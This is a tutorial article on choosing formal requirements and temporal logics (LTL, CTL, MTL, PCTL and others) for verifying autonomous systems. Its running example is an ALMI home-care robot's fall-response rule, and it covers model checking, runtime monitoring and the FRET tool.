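# Choosing Formal Requirements and Logics for Autonomous Systems

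## Where the requirements come from and what makes them formal

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without a human operator choosing each one. Examples include driverless cars, drones and home-care robots, as well as some programs with no physical body, such as automated share traders. People who build, license or live with these systems want evidence that they behave properly. One way to get it is formal verification, which means proving mathematically, or checking exhaustively with a tool, that the system meets its requirements. A requirement states what the system must, must not or should preferably do, and it usually starts out as an ordinary sentence. To use it in a verification tool, someone has to translate it into a formal specification, which is written in a language with a mathematical meaning.

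In *Verifiable Autonomy*, a talk on verification tools, the computer scientist Michael Fisher (2015) asked, "what logical properties shall we verify?" He answered with a slide in which safety, security, ethics, preferences and regulations all feed into a single box of formal requirements, labelled "typically modal, temporal, probabilistic logics". The slide gives no method for deriving formal requirements from these five sources.

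His next example explains the label. It concerns a patient, a controller program and a helper robot:

in_danger(patient) ⇒ B[controller, ≥ 0.95] ◇[≤ 2 min] G[helper] assist(patient)

Fisher gives the example of a requirement that, if the patient is in danger, the controller believes with at least 95% probability that within two minutes the helper will have the goal of assisting. "Believes" and "has the goal" are modal operators, which here refer to entries that an agent program keeps in its memory. "Within two minutes" is temporal, and the 95% is probabilistic. The role of the probability is ambiguous, because Fisher's English version has the controller believing *that there is a probability of 95%*, while his gloss on the formula has it believing *with* 95% probability. The 95% could therefore be part of what the controller believes or a measure of how strongly it believes it, and a requirement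 given to a tool has to specify which.

Few requirements need anything this complex. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, a tutorial with the same title as the talk, Fisher and Dennis acknowledged that they had no full verification system for such mixtures, and added that many requirements are logically very simple. The section on choosing a logic discusses how much logic a given requirement needs.

### The ALMI robot

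A useful running example is a prototype home-care robot from the Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI) project. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a worked case. The robot's user lives at home with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The project chose two tasks for the robot together with potential users and carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona. In the first, the robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and giving reminders of the steps. In the second, it calls emergency support if it detects the user lying on the floor or if there is a fire.

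The robot is a TIAGo, a wheeled model with one arm, made by PAL Robotics. According to a University of Toronto page, the arm reaches 87 cm and carries 3 kg, and the base moves at up to 1 m/s. The robot has a 3D camera on its head, a laser scanner for navigation, and software for recognising and producing speech. It stores the locations of household items, tracks the progress of the cooking, and has to cope when the phone rings or the lights go out.

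A list of named capabilities is a more useful description for someone writing requirements. Some are events, such as HumanOnFloor, SmokeDetectorAlarm and CallEmergencySupport. Others are measures that the robot can look up when it needs them, such as userOccupied and humanAssents. The list limits what a requirement can mention, since a rule about upset users is useless if the robot can't detect when a user is upset.

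### Five kinds of demand

Engineers usually write the safety requirements, and often include a number. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. This requirement is precise and allows some accidents by design. But engineers can't confirm directly that a vehicle meets it before release, because they would have to put the unverified vehicle on the road to collect the hours. They have to derive from the requirement what the sensors, actuators and control system must each achieve.

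Security requirements come from considering what an adversary might do. The ALMI robot's record of household items amounts to a partial inventory of the owner's home, so a security engineer acting for the owner might require that no outsider can read it. Allowing some rate of failure makes little sense here, because an attacker will look for a sequence of events in which the protection fails, and nobody can take back leaked information.

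Regulations come from a public authority and bind everyone, but they can be inexact. The Rules of the Air, as Fisher and Dennis quote them, require two aircraft approaching head-on, "or approximately so", to turn right. A program needs a specific angle to apply this rule, whereas a pilot can judge what "approximately" covers. Breaking a regulation is normally unlawful but occasionally correct. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a drone that is about to crash and can either cross a geofence (a boundary it is forbidden to cross) into unpopulated land or obey it and come down among people. The drone should warn air traffic control and cross the geofence.

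Ethical requirements rest on principles that people accept, whether or not a law backs them, and these principles are much too vague for a machine. One ALMI rule requires the robot to call for help within four minutes of a fall, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call. The exception is based on respect for human autonomy, for which Calinescu and colleagues use assent as a measurable stand-in. The University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* page lists four people who wrote the robot's rules: a computer scientist, an engineer, a social and moral psychologist, and someone with expertise in moral psychology and law. The discussion of ethical and social requirements covers rules of this when-then-unless form, known as SLEEC rules.

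Preferences have the least authority and can be the hardest requirements to obtain. A user who is on the phone may want the meal reminder later. Only the user can say so, and getting it wrong once causes some irritation. Calinescu and colleagues note that developers may not learn what a particular person prefers until the robot is in the home. At design time, they can at best leave a place for the preference.

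Leahy and colleagues explain why legal and ethical demands are new to verification. Designers used to settle them in advance, outside the verification process, because a human made the important decisions. When the machine decides, whether it acts lawfully depends on its behaviour, so the demand has to become something a tool can test. However, putting everything into Fisher's single category loses information. A plain temporal formula is true or false of a run, and the notation doesn't record that one formula came from a statute and another from someone's preference about reminders, or that one of them should give way.

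### Propositions, traces and formulas

A proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each moment. Three propositions for the ALMI robot are *fallen* (the user is on the floor), *asked* (the robot is asking whether to call for help) and *called* (the robot is calling). A trace is the record of one run, and a short one might go like this.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
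| fallen | true | true | true |
| asked | false | true | false |
| called | false | false | true |

A formula combines propositions using "not", "and", "or", "implies" and operators about time. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs, the common operators are always (□), eventually (◇), next (○) and until (U). LTL formulas apply to endless traces, so we assume step 3 repeats forever.

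| Formula | Read aloud, standing at step 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| □ fallen | "now and always, the user is on the floor" | true |
| ◇ called | "now or at some later step, the robot calls" | true, at step 3 |
| ○ asked | "at the very next step, the robot asks" | true |
| ○ called | "at the very next step, the robot calls" | false, the call comes a step later |
| fallen U called | "the user is on the floor until the robot calls" | true |

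"Until" is stronger in LTL than in everyday speech because it requires the second event to happen. If the robot never called, *fallen U called* would be false no matter how long the user lay there.

Temporal operators can be nested. For example, □(fallen → ◇ called) means that whenever the user is on the floor, the robot calls then or later. This could serve as a first attempt at the emergency rule, but it sets no deadline, so a robot that calls days later still satisfies it. Adding a deadline requires a logic that can express time limits.

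Logicians sort such formulas into two broad kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example □ ¬collision. A finite stretch of trace is enough to refute it, because nothing that happens after a collision can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch can refute it, because the good thing may still happen later. The emergency rule without a deadline is a liveness property. Adding "within four minutes" makes it a safety property, because the rule is violated once four minutes pass without a call. "Safety" in this sense has little to do with physical harm. The ban on outsiders changing the robot's settings is also a safety property, although it comes from security.

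Engineers also need to describe all the possible runs at once. A system model does this with a set of states and the possible moves between them. Each path through the states is a trace.

### Proof, model checking and runtime monitoring

In a proof, the verifier writes down everything the system can do as one large logical formula S, and then shows that S implies the requirement R. A program called a proof assistant checks the steps. The method can cover infinitely many states, and engineers can often replay an old proof after changing the system, repairing only the parts that break. But the method also demands the most skill. A failed proof doesn't produce an example of bad behaviour, so the user has to work out whether the system is wrong or the proof attempt was poor.

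Model checking automates the search. Fisher and Dennis illustrate it with a tiny program that picks a number *x* from 1 to 4 and then moves it one step at a time towards 2. The requirement is ◇(x = 2). The model checker takes the negation, □(x ≠ 2), and looks for a run of the program that satisfies it. The possible runs are 2; 1, 2; 3, 2; and 4, 3, 2. All of them reach 2, so the requirement holds. If one did not, the tool would return it as a counterexample. Calinescu and colleagues give a counterexample for a candidate ALMI design in which the engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to get assent and call, which is a minute over the limit. Fisher favours a variant called program model checking, in which the tool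 explores the agent's actual code instead of a model of it. This removes one source of error but takes minutes or hours, where ordinary model checkers take seconds.

Runtime monitoring (also called runtime verification) checks the formula against the real system while it runs. The monitor reads time-stamped data from sensors or software and reports whether the requirement holds. It needs no model of everything the system might do, but it covers only the run in progress. Detecting a violation is too late if even one would be unacceptable. Detection also does not determine how the system should respond. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous conditions. A monitor for ◇ called can report success but never failure, for the reason just given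 about liveness.

When model checking shows that a system satisfies a formula, it thus shows only that the formula holds on every trace of the model. Testing in the real environment is needed to find out whether the model matches the machine. Checking the system against the formula also can't show whether the formula captures what people wanted. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives the example of an air traffic controller program that must keep the airspace free of conflicts. The program can satisfy this requirement by grounding all aircraft, so it also needs a requirement to grant take-off requests within a reasonable time. Safety properties on their own often have this weakness, because a system can usually satisfy them by doing nothing.

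### Decisions and control

It also matters which part of the system the formula is about. An autopilot can hold a course and keep an aircraft level, while the human pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. Fisher proposes replacing the pilot with a "rational agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans from which one can read off the reasons for each choice. Formal verification covers the agent, which chooses among finitely many options. The low-level control system has to deal with an endlessly varied physical environment, so it mostly gets testing, along with mathematical analysis where feasible.

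Fisher and Dennis applied this to a drone agent with 36 plans. The Rules of the Air require turns near an aerodrome to go left unless the pilot has other instructions. Their version expresses this rule as a formula about the agent's beliefs. If the agent believes that it is changing heading, believes that it is near an aerodrome and does not believe that it has other instructions, then it does not believe that it is turning right.

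The ALMI work makes a similar division. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes a planner that chooses routes and the order of tasks, and a probabilistic model checker that estimates each candidate plan's chance of success before the robot sets off. If a person then steps somewhere unexpected, onboard sensors and safety mechanisms prevent a collision.

Two versions of the emergency rule, □(fallen → ◇ called) and □(B fallen → ◇ called), where B means "the robot believes", show what this leaves out. If a table blocks the camera, the robot can satisfy the second without calling anyone while its user lies on the floor. A model checker can establish the second from the agent's code, given some assumptions about the control system, but establishing the first also requires evidence about the camera and the software that recognises a fall. Fisher acknowledges this limitation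 and describes his method as verifying what a system tries to do and why. That seems a reasonable standard for a drone's compliance with traffic rules, since we judge human pilots in much the same way. For a robot that has to notice falls, however, perception may well account for most of the risk.

The approach also depends on systems having a separate decision-making agent small enough to verify. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said his evidence that such designs are spreading was anecdotal. He also said engineers should keep the agent as small as possible, because verifying a very large one is probably infeasible.

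His question also applies to software agents built on language models. Calinescu and colleagues count AI chatbots among the systems that need explicit norms. A chatbot for remote healthcare, for instance, should adapt its content, tone and volume to a patient's culture and disabilities. A large language model contains no list of 36 plans for a checker to step through. Developers can still put monitors around it, and Calinescu and colleagues propose runtime guardrails that constrain an agent's actions when a rule applies. But somebody must first decide which propositions the guardrail should evaluate, and "the tone suits this patient" is much harder to define than "the smoke alarm is sounding".

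## From a source document to a precise sentence

Choosing propositions is one part of the work that comes before using any logic. Someone has to find the passages that set requirements for the system, break them into parts, replace the vague words, and write down any unstated assumptions about the system's environment. In *Specification*, a paper that grew out of a 2016 talk, Rozier called specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. She gave figures from two studies of automated air traffic control. In the first, preparing the inputs took over 100 person-hours, and the model checker then ran for less than 10 hours. In the follow-on study, which covered a large range of candidate designs, preparing the inputs took over 1,000 person-hours, and the 1,620 checks averaged about five minutes each.

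These figures cover models of the system as well as formulas, and Rozier doesn't give separate totals. She singles out the formulas because the modelling may get easier. Synthesis tools can already build some system models automatically, but somebody still has to write the formula they build from. She also cites estimates that engineers introduce 70% of faults in the early design phases and find only 3.5% of faults there.

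### Selecting the passages

According to Rozier, some critical systems never had a formal set of requirements, and other projects define theirs only during testing. Where requirements exist, a single sentence may mix a description of the system, a requirement on its behaviour and a legal argument that it complies. For example, a document for the home-care robot might contain the sentence "The head camera lets the robot call for help when the user falls, as the care contract requires." The only behavioural requirement here is that the robot call for help when the user falls. The camera belongs in the system model and the contract in a note on the requirement's source.

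Some documents are too long to formalise whole. The Rules of the Air run to some 15,000 words. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone project that took three passages from them: the head-on rule, the left-turn rule near an aerodrome, and a ban on taxiing without permission. A proof about these three passages doesn't cover the rest, so the engineers need to record what they left out and why. Some passages may have to be left out for now. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of rules that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do.

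Other documents contain too little. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes an aircraft engine controller for which the industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English. The formal set grew to 42, and the 28 additions came from discussions with domain experts and from 20 test cases, so the partner's engineers evidently knew a good deal that their requirements left out.

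### Structured English

Farrell and colleagues used the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), a free program from NASA's Ames Research Center. Users write requirements in FRETISH, a restricted form of English whose sentences have fixed fields. The *scope* gives the modes of operation in which the requirement applies, and the *condition* triggers it. The *component* names the part of the system responsible, the *timing* sets when the response is due, and the *response* states what must then be true. The section on probabilistic requirements covers an optional field for probabilities. One requirement for a robot that helps people dress reads "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". Its scope is empty, so the requirement applies to the whole run.

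FRET interprets an empty timing field as "eventually", as Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*. Under one of the engine requirements, the controller must satisfy its control objectives if sensor faults occur while it is tracking the pilot's commands. The requirement specifies no timing, so a controller that recovers an hour after the fault complies with it.

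The dressing robot comes from *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), which started from 146 English requirements that other researchers had derived from a hazard analysis. One covered a user who obstructs the robot's path. It recommended tracking the user's position, alerting the user at a boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. A formula can't contain "and/or", so Chakraborty and colleagues split the requirement into three. One of the three was identical to a requirement from another stage of the task. After the splitting and merging, 117 distinct sentences remained.

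Merging requirements can lose part of their meaning, though. One requirement was that the robot listen for speech while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same sentence, which says that the robot must stop its feedback when it *detects* speech. A robot that never listens never detects speech, so it satisfies that sentence trivially.

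Vague words need numbers, which in the dressing study came from a domain expert with experience of laboratory dressing experiments. "Timely" became 5 ticks (time steps) in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, depending on the situation. "A high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions became a probability of at least 0.9, which allows the robot to miss one potential collision in ten. Someone who read only the English might have expected better, and stating the number lets them object. The whole exercise took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the expert. Chakraborty and colleagues did not count how many of those discussions changed a formula, so we can't tell from the study how often a first attempt was wrong.

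Leahy and colleagues argue that autonomy makes precise requirements harder to write because people rely on a human operator to do whatever is "reasonable", which is obvious to a human but very difficult to write as a set of requirements. Engineers are also used to writing requirements for fairly narrow operating conditions, but the requirements for a robot in a home have to cover the visitors and bystanders it will meet.

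### Specification patterns

Many requirements have the same shape, so engineers can reuse existing formulas. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett presented a pattern system based on this idea in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999). According to the lecture slides *SPECS Patterns*, they developed it by examining over 500 temporal specifications. They sorted the patterns by what a requirement means, so an engineer doesn't have to start from the structure of a formula. Three of the patterns are especially useful here.

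| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Example for the home-care robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never happens | □ ¬P | The robot never hits a person |
| Response | whenever P happens, Q happens then or later | □(P → ◇Q) | After a smoke alarm, the robot calls |
| Precedence | P does not happen before Q has | ¬P W Q | The robot does not call before it has asked |

The W is "weak until". It works like "until", except that Q need never happen as long as P never does either.

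English sentences often don't distinguish response from precedence. "The robot calls for help when the user falls" could be a response property, meaning that every fall leads to a call, or a precedence property, meaning that the robot makes no call before there has been a fall. The writer probably wants both, because a robot that calls for help every morning can satisfy the response property, and one that never calls satisfies the precedence property.

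Each pattern also has a scope, such as the stretch between two events, and it matters whether the scope includes the events themselves. Suppose the robot must not move its arm between the user taking hold of it and letting go. *Property Specification Pattern Notes*, a companion to the catalogue, shows how an extra "next" operator allows the arm to still be moving at the step when the user takes hold. The notes also include constrained patterns, which forbid some other event between two events. With one of these, an engineer could require a call after a fall and forbid the robot to start a new errand before the call.

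Such differences can be small, as with FRET's "before". One dressing requirement is that the robot must perform the dressing correctly before the task counts as complete. The formula FRET generates requires correct dressing at a strictly earlier step, while the precedence pattern in the table also accepts both at the same step. If the robot's software sets the two variables together, it satisfies the pattern but violates FRET's formula.

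Rozier's broader objections are that the catalogue's formulas often don't match their informal definitions and that smaller patterns can't be combined into larger ones. Later researchers replaced the formulas with automata (diagrams of states and permitted moves), which fixed some of these problems but made the specifications harder to check for mistakes.

Menghi and colleagues (2019) found hardly any robot missions in the software-engineering literature, so they built a catalogue for robots in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*. They collected mission specification problems, grouped similar ones into a tree, and gave each LTL pattern an automaton that shows exactly which behaviours it allows. Robot missions often concern places. Sogokon and colleagues, for instance, formalise a surveillance task as ◇ robAtB ∧ ◇ robAtC and so on, with one term for each region near a window. This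 formula allows the robot to visit the regions in any order and stop after one round. If the robot has to keep patrolling, each term needs □◇ ("again and again") instead of ◇.

*Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) tests existing robot patterns on 116 formalised requirements from the literature on space missions. The existing patterns applied, but five new patterns and several variants were also needed. So the patterns seem to transfer reasonably well, but an engineer in a new field should expect gaps. The mix of patterns also changes. In the dressing study, 82 of the 117 sentences used "immediately" or "before", whereas the four projects that Farrell and colleagues describe relied mostly on "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint".

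### A worked example

Take the sentence "the robot must get help promptly if the user falls". The component is the robot. "Get help" could mean that the robot places a call, that somebody answers, or that somebody arrives. The robot fully controls only the first, so let the response be *called*. For "promptly" we can borrow the four-minute limit from the ALMI rules. The assent exception is left out to keep the formulas short. In FRETISH, a first version is:

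Upon fallen Robot shall within 4 minutes satisfy called

FRET compiles the sentence piece by piece, and Mavridou and colleagues set out the steps. (Their algorithm also adds probability operators, which make no difference here.) The timing field comes first. "Within 4 minutes" turns the response into ◇[≤4] called, where we let each step last one minute. Next comes the condition. "Upon" refers to the moment at which *fallen* becomes true, which the algorithm recognises one step early, as "not fallen now, fallen at the next step". It therefore puts a "next" in front of the response as well. It then adds a second clause for a user who is already on the floor when the run begins. The scope is empty, so nothing restricts the result:

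□((¬fallen ∧ ○fallen) → ○◇[≤4] called) ∧ (fallen → ◇[≤4] called)

Without the second clause, a robot that someone switches on while the user is lying on the floor would have no duty to call.

The original version of FRET had 8 options for scope, 2 for condition and 10 for timing, which makes 160 combinations. Mavridou and colleagues raised the total to 560. FRET works out a formula for each combination in advance and fills in only the names as the user types. To test the formulas, the researchers generated small random models, used a separate method to compute the expected verdict on each, and compared it with the model checker's verdict. The test is not exhaustive, but it is decent evidence that the formula matches the FRETISH sentence. It can't show that the sentence matches what its writer meant. To help users check that, FRET offers explanations in words and diagrams and an interactive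 simulation, which Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues describe in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*.

And the English sentence has other defensible readings. If nobody comes after the first call, perhaps the robot should call again. Replacing "upon" with "whenever", a keyword that Mavridou and colleagues added, makes the duty apply at every step at which the user is on the floor:

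□(fallen → ◇[≤4] called)

This is the response pattern with a deadline, and it looks simpler but requires more. In one run, the user falls at minute 1, the robot calls once at minute 3, and the user gets up at minute 9 and stays up.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fallen | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
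| called | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The "upon" version is true, because the call came two minutes after the fall. The "whenever" version is false, because at minute 4 the user is still on the floor and there is no call from minute 4 to minute 8. To satisfy it, the robot would have to keep calling until the user is up. The first attempt in the previous section, □(fallen → ◇ called), also requires a call at or after every moment the user is on the floor, even though it sets no deadline.

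A user who slips and gets straight up again may not want any call at all. To allow for this, the response can be "called or no longer fallen":

Upon fallen Robot shall within 4 minutes satisfy (called | !fallen)

If the user falls at minute 1, is up at minute 2 and the robot never calls, this version is true and the other two are false. A carer might still prefer one of the others, because a fall can matter even if the person gets up. Logic can't settle which version to use, but the formulas give the user and the carer something definite to disagree about. A short trace is probably a better way to show them the choice than a formula.

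### Propositions and sensors

So far *fallen* has meant that the user is on the floor. In the running system it is a variable that software sets, and the blocked camera in the previous section showed how the variable can differ from the user's actual state. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) points out that sensor input can be noisy and unreliable and that object recognition is often inherently statistical. A proof about the formula does not correct these errors. If the detector misses one fall in twenty, the system will make no call for those falls, even if the proof is sound.

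The choice of reading affects how much harm a detector error can do. If the user is lying on the floor and the detector loses sight of them for one step every three minutes, then under the "called or no longer fallen" version each lapse counts as the user getting up, and each recovery starts a new four-minute period. The robot never has to call, and a model checker would correctly report that the formula holds. Under the plain "upon" version, the first detection starts a deadline that only a call can meet, but the robot must also call after every false alarm.

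Engineers can filter out some false alarms by requiring the condition to last. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), which uses FRET to build monitors for robots, gives an example in which high current consumption and high wind speed must persist for a count of 10 before the robot has to respond. It then has 10 seconds to bring the current down. Requiring persistence would also stop a single bad camera frame from triggering an emergency call, but it would make a flickering detector less likely to trigger one when it should.

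Engineers can also write separate requirements for the detector and for the decision. Leahy and colleagues discuss the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", which requires perceiving the pedestrian, deciding what to do and doing it. They note that verifying each step may be feasible but that combining the results is hard. For the fall, the engineers could divide the four minutes so that the detector must report a fall within one minute and the robot must call within three minutes of the report. If both requirements hold, the call comes within four minutes of the fall. A model checker can cover only the decision to call, so the detector needs experiments, such as staged falls with a separate record of when each one happened.

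Monitors can also check the sensors themselves. Rozier lists several kinds of check that her team found useful on unmanned aircraft. A range check rejects readings outside a sensor's limits, such as readings from a laser altimeter above its ceiling. A rate check rejects impossible changes, such as an aircraft appearing to fall faster than gravity allows. A relationship check compares sensors that ought to agree, such as three altimeters. On the home-care robot, a rate check could flag a user who seems to jump from the kitchen to the bedroom floor in one second. These checks catch only implausible readings, so they would miss a plausible but false report that the floor is empty.

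Sometimes the proposition in a requirement is poorly defined. One requirement for a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages in orbit was that the vehicle's position must never equal its target's. If "position" means a centre point, the two bodies will collide long before their positions are equal, so the proposition should compare a distance with a threshold. Farrell and colleagues report that running monitors for this system, in simulation and on a physical test bed, exposed bugs in the requirements, which they then corrected. FRETISH also has no way to write "for every sensor", so the researchers in the engine project had to imitate it with a naming convention.

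### Assumptions about the environment

Suppose the user's family insists that "get help" means somebody answers the call. The robot can't guarantee that, because the phone line may be down or the emergency centre busy. The requirement only makes sense with an assumption, for example that the line works and somebody answers within a minute. Sogokon and colleagues describe the common practice of stating such assumptions in a contract, under which the system guarantees the response if the environment behaves as assumed.

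Other people are the hardest part of the environment to make assumptions about. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers not to pull out in a way that causes another driver to slow down. Whether a car can comply depends on what the other driver might do, so engineers have to assume limits on that driver's behaviour. If a real driver exceeds those limits, the safety claim is no longer supported.

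Assumptions about how a run begins are easy to forget. Chakraborty and colleagues used FRET to check whether any system could satisfy their requirements together. In four of the six categories, the check failed at the first step because they had not specified the initial states of the robot, the user and the garment. They left the missing assumptions to future work.

A contract also creates a loophole, because a formula of the form "assumption → guarantee" is true whenever the assumption is false. If the phone line is dead, the robot satisfies the contract by doing nothing. Engineers therefore need a way to detect a failed assumption and a second requirement for what the robot does then, such as sounding a loud alarm. Leahy and colleagues report that there has been less work on specifying such fallbacks than on specifying the desired behaviour. They also want methods that can tell whether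 a system has left the conditions it was designed for or its model of those conditions was wrong from the start. Carmakers can describe these conditions by listing road types, weather and times of day, but homes vary in different ways and have no equally settled list.

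## Choosing a logic for a requirement

A precisely worded requirement can still call for any of several logics. LTL has operators for what happens along a single trace, but none for what could have happened instead or for what the robot believed at the time. Sogokon and colleagues point out that judging whether a machine's actions were justified may require reasoning about its beliefs, which takes a different logic. It is also a mistake to choose a logic so expressive that no tool can check the requirement.

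### Questions to ask of a sentence

A sensible procedure is to start from LTL and leave it only when the sentence needs something LTL lacks. Five questions bring this out.

1. Does the sentence concern one run, the futures still open, or several runs compared? Imagine giving an inspector a complete (if necessary endless) recording of one run. If the recording is enough to tell whether the robot broke the requirement, so is LTL. If the inspector also needs to know what the robot could have done instead, the sentence needs a branching-time logic such as CTL. If the inspector needs a second recording for comparison, the sentence is a hyperproperty, and HyperLTL can express it.
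2. Does it need a clock, measured quantities or probabilities? Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds to LTL's operators, signal temporal logic (STL) also compares measured quantities with thresholds, and PCTL bounds the probability of an event. A number in the sentence doesn't settle the matter, though. If nobody cares by how much the robot exceeds a speed limit, the proposition *too_fast* will do.
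3. Is it about outcomes, or about what the system believes and intends? Suppose a faulty sensor misleads the robot, which then acts sensibly on the information it has. If that still counts as a violation, the sentence is about outcomes. Otherwise it needs operators for belief and intention.
4. Is it about what an adversary can bring about? "Possible" in CTL means only that some path exists, perhaps one on which everybody cooperates. A strategic logic expresses what one party can achieve whatever the others do.
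5. Is it a duty that the robot can breach, with exceptions? An LTL formula is simply false on a run that violates it, whether the robot called a minute late or never. If the source document goes on to state what the robot owes after a breach, or if other rules can override this one, deontic logic or defeasible rules fit better. A single exception known in advance doesn't require either, because it can go into the condition, as in □((fallen ∧ assents) → ◇ called).

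| The sentence concerns | Logic | Example for the home-care robot |
|---|---|---|
| one run with no fixed end | LTL | After a smoke alarm, the robot calls for help |
| one task that ends | LTL on finite traces (LTLf) | Before the cooking task ends, the robot reminds the user to turn off the hob |
| the futures still open | CTL | It is always possible for the robot to return to its dock |
| several runs compared | HyperLTL | An outsider who watches the robot's network traffic can't tell whether the user is at home |
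| a deadline | MTL | The robot calls within four minutes of a fall |
| a measured quantity | STL | Within a metre of a person, the robot moves at no more than 0.3 m/s |
| a probability | PCTL | The robot fetches the right ingredient with probability at least 0.95 |
| what the program believes or intends | temporal logic with belief, goal and intention operators | If the robot believes the user has fallen, it comes to intend to call |
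| what an adversary can bring about | strategic logic | No visitor has a way of making the robot unlock the front door |
| a duty with breaches and exceptions | deontic logic or defeasible rules | The robot must knock before entering the bedroom, except in an emergency, and must tell the user if it failed to knock |

One sentence can match several rows. Splitting it is worth trying before combining logics, since each part may then have its own tool.

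Researchers have used much of this range on real robots. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) examined 156 papers published from 2007 to 2018 and judged 63 of them in scope. Their table of projects includes a home assistant robot with LTL requirements, a foraging swarm with PCTL and the probabilistic model checker PRISM, and traffic cameras with a version of CTL that has clocks. The survey predates the current wave of systems built on language models, and published case studies can't show how often teams regretted their choice of logic.

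### One future or many

CTL attaches a path quantifier to every temporal operator. A means "on every path from here" and E means "on at least one path from here". The usual symbols for the temporal operators are G for "always" and F for "eventually". The requirement that the robot can always return to the dock is then AG EF *dock*, which means that from every state the robot can get into (AG), some path leads to the dock (EF).

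No LTL formula is equivalent to the CTL formula AG EF *dock*, which is true when the robot can reach the dock from every state it can get into. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent, and a robot starts in the living room. At each step it can stay there or drive to the dock, and from the dock it can drive back. AG EF *dock* is true in this model, so φ is true on every trace, including the one in which the robot stays in the living room forever. If someone locks the door to the room with the dock, that trace is the only one left, so φ still holds. But the robot can no longer reach the dock, so AG EF *dock* is false, and the two formulas are not equivalent.

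The argument is a version of one in *Computation Tree Logic* (Katoen, 2019). *Model-Checking* (Kfoury, 2018) states the general fact behind it, that removing paths from a system never makes a true LTL formula false but can make a true CTL formula false.

The closest LTL formula is □◇ *dock*, under which the robot must return again and again. Randour, in *Computation tree logic*, draws the same distinction between returning and being able to return. In the model with the unlocked door, □◇ *dock* is false because the robot can stay in the living room. A household that wants a charged robot every morning probably wants □◇ *dock*, preferably with a deadline. AG EF *dock* is better for requiring that the robot never gets itself stuck. But a runtime monitor can't check AG EF *dock*, because a record of one run doesn't include the routes the robot could have taken but didn't.

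LTL can also express requirements that CTL cannot. One is "eventually docked for good", which is FG *dock* in LTL, or ◇□ *dock* in the notation used so far. The obvious CTL candidate, AF AG *dock*, is stronger because it requires every run to reach a state from which the robot can no longer leave the dock. Suppose a robot starts on its dock and may leave at any step for one last errand, after which it returns and stays. In every run, the robot either never leaves or comes back for good, so FG *dock* is true. But in the run where it never leaves, the errand remains possible at every step, so the run never reaches the required state and AF AG *dock* is false.

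This rules out only one candidate. To rule out all of them, Katoen uses two series of models. For each number *n*, the *n*th model in one series satisfies FG *dock* and the *n*th model in the other violates it, yet every CTL formula of length up to *n* has the same truth value on both (the proof is by induction on *n*). Any CTL formula has some finite length *n*, so it has the same truth value on both *n*th models and cannot be equivalent to FG *dock*.

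According to Kfoury, LTL can't express possibility and CTL can't express fairness assumptions, such as "if the lift is free again and again, the robot gets to use it". The larger logic CTL* contains both. Many requirements can be written in either LTL or CTL. For example, the absence pattern □ ¬P is equivalent to AG ¬P in CTL, and the response pattern □(P → ◇Q) is equivalent to AG(P → AF Q). Katoen also gives a test, due to Clarke and Draghicescu, for whether a CTL formula has an LTL equivalent. Deleting the formula's As and Es produces an equivalent LTL formula if one exists. For AG EF *dock*, the deletion leaves GF *dock*, or □◇ *dock*, which has a different meaning, so AG EF *dock* has no LTL equivalent.

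### Tasks that end

Standard LTL is defined on infinite traces, so the short example trace of a fall had to repeat its last step forever. This is awkward for a task that ends, such as cooking a pasta dish. LTL on finite traces (LTLf) uses the same symbols but evaluates them on traces that have a last step.

*Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the definition of LTLf. The most visible change from LTL is in "next", because ○p is true only if there is a next step and p holds there, so ○p is always false at the last step. For example, the rule that the robot listens for an answer at the step after each reminder, □(reminded → ○ listening), is false on any trace that ends with a reminder. LTLf also has a "weak next" operator, which is always true at the last step, and an engineer has to decide which of the two the requirement needs.

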